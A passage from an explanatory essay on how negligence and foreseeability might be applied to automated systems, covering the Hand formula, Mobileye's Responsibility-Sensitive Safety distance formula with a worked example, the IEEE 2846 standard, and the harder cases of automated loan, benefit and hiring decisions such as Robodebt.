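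After an accident, investigators would compare the real car with this reasonable one using the Hand formula. They would call the accident foreseeable if the extra cost of acting reasonably was less than the expected loss. Kraus and colleagues work through two cases in which a child follows a ball into the road. They assign a cost of $1,869,000 to a death, $162,000 to a serious injury and $7,100 to an incident without injury.

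| | Speeding on a quiet street | Within the limit on a busy highway |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of stopping abruptly | 28,000 | 1,878,000 |
| Chance of death | 60% | 45% |
| Chance of serious injury | 25% | 15% |
| Chance of no accident | 15% | 40% |
| Expected loss | 1,162,965 | 868,190 |
| Result | Foreseeable | Unforeseeable |

In the highway example, the method classifies the accident as unforeseeable even though, two seconds before the collision, the car has a 60% chance of killing or seriously injuring the child. The accident seems to have been foreseeable but not reasonably avoidable, because stopping would have caused another crash. A court would want to distinguish the two, since someone who foresees a danger they can't safely avoid at the last moment may still have been careless earlier.

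The result also depends on estimates that are easy to dispute. The cost of stopping on the highway appears to be based on the near-certain death of a passenger. If the chance of that death were 40%, the cost would fall to about 757,000 and the same accident would become foreseeable.

Kraus and colleagues present this as a research agenda and list many of the gaps themselves. For example, investigators would have to choose the moment at which to calculate the probabilities, and there is no agreed set of right answers to test the method against. Using the library also still requires a judgement about what is reasonable, which the validator would now make.

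### A formula for safe distance

Carmakers have taken the calculation furthest for the narrower question of how much room to leave behind the car in front. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), at the driving technology company Mobileye, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which turns the duty of care in negligence law into mathematical rules. Under RSS, a car can't avoid every accident, because others may hit it, but it should never cause one and should allow for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

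They wanted rules because test driving alone can't prove that a self-driving car is safe enough. Human drivers have roughly one fatal accident per million hours. Showing that a self-driving car is a thousand times safer would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and testers would have to start again after any change to its software.

*Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) sets out the formula for the minimum distance between two cars travelling in the same direction:

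*d* = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + ρ*a*)² / (2*b*ᵣ) − *v*₍f₎² / (2*b*₍f₎).

Here *v*ᵣ and *v*₍f₎ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car might accelerate at up to *a* before it responds. After that it brakes at *b*ᵣ or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than *b*₍f₎.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. The response time is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 3 m/s², *b*ᵣ is 4 m/s² and *b*₍f₎ is 8 m/s².

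1. While responding, the rear car travels 10 + 0.375 = 10.4 metres and speeds up to 21.5 m/s.
2. It then needs 21.5² / 8 = 57.8 metres to stop.
3. The front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 metres.
4. The rear car therefore needs a gap of 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that following the RSS rules is mathematically proven to prevent collisions. But this guarantee holds only if the assumptions behind it are true, and changing one of them can greatly change the safe distance the rules require.

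| Assumption changed | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or harder | 24 m |
| Front car brakes at 6 m/s² at most | 35 m |
| Response time is 1 second | 63 m |
| Front car could stop instantly | 68 m |

The case in the last row could happen if the front car hit a stationary lorry. A car that always allowed for this would be safer in that case, but other drivers would keep pulling into the gap it left. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that overly defensive driving confuses people and blocks traffic. Choosing 8 m/s² therefore means deciding which dangers a careful driver may ignore. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted companies to settle such values with regulators.

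### Who chooses the assumptions

The engineering association IEEE has turned these choices into a standard, IEEE 2846, published in 2022. It sets out the minimum assumptions that developers must consider about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users. The properties involved include road users' speed, direction, braking and response time, and RSS was one of the models that the working group reviewed (IEEE, 2021). IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) gives the example of a pedestrian on the pavement. The pedestrian could jump sideways into the road at any moment, but a car programmed to allow for this with every pedestrian could hardly drive down a street.

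The standard specifies which assumptions developers should make, but not the value of each. IEEE (2024) offers separate guidance on finding and checking suitable values. Engineers can measure how hard drivers brake, but someone still has to decide whether to prepare for the hardest braking in a thousand journeys or in a million.

Much of that influence lies with industry. According to IEEE (2022), Jack Weast of Intel, which owned Mobileye, chaired the working group for more than two years. Francesca Favaro of Waymo then became acting chair, with Kevin Gay of Uber as secretary. These people know the technology, but their employers gain from assumptions that their cars can meet. Pedestrians have as much at stake in the numbers but are much less likely to take part in the working group.

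### Why loans, benefits and jobs are harder

Credit, welfare and hiring have no equivalent to the rule that two cars shouldn't collide, which everyone accepts and anyone can check by measuring the distance between them. An applicant who is refused a loan may lose her job because she can't replace her car, or she may be spared a debt she couldn't repay. If 400 people apply for one job, 399 will be disappointed whatever the software does, and whether it wronged any of them depends on what counts as a fair choice.

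Organizations also have worse data on the effects of their automated decisions than engineers have on how cars brake. A bank rarely learns what happened to the people it refused, and an agency that stops a benefit may never learn that the claimant was evicted. Negligence law gives less protection against purely financial losses than against injuries, so courts have settled fewer questions about foreseeability for these decisions.

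The scenario library transfers to software and data better than the formula does. An agency could collect difficult cases from appeals, complaints and advice organisations, and test its software on them before each update. A single test case of a claimant who worked for half the year would have exposed the error in Robodebt's income averaging. Caseworkers and claimants would know better than engineers which cases are missing.

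Such a library can't make anyone act on the results. Robodebt and the Dutch childcare repayments both continued despite warnings from inside government.
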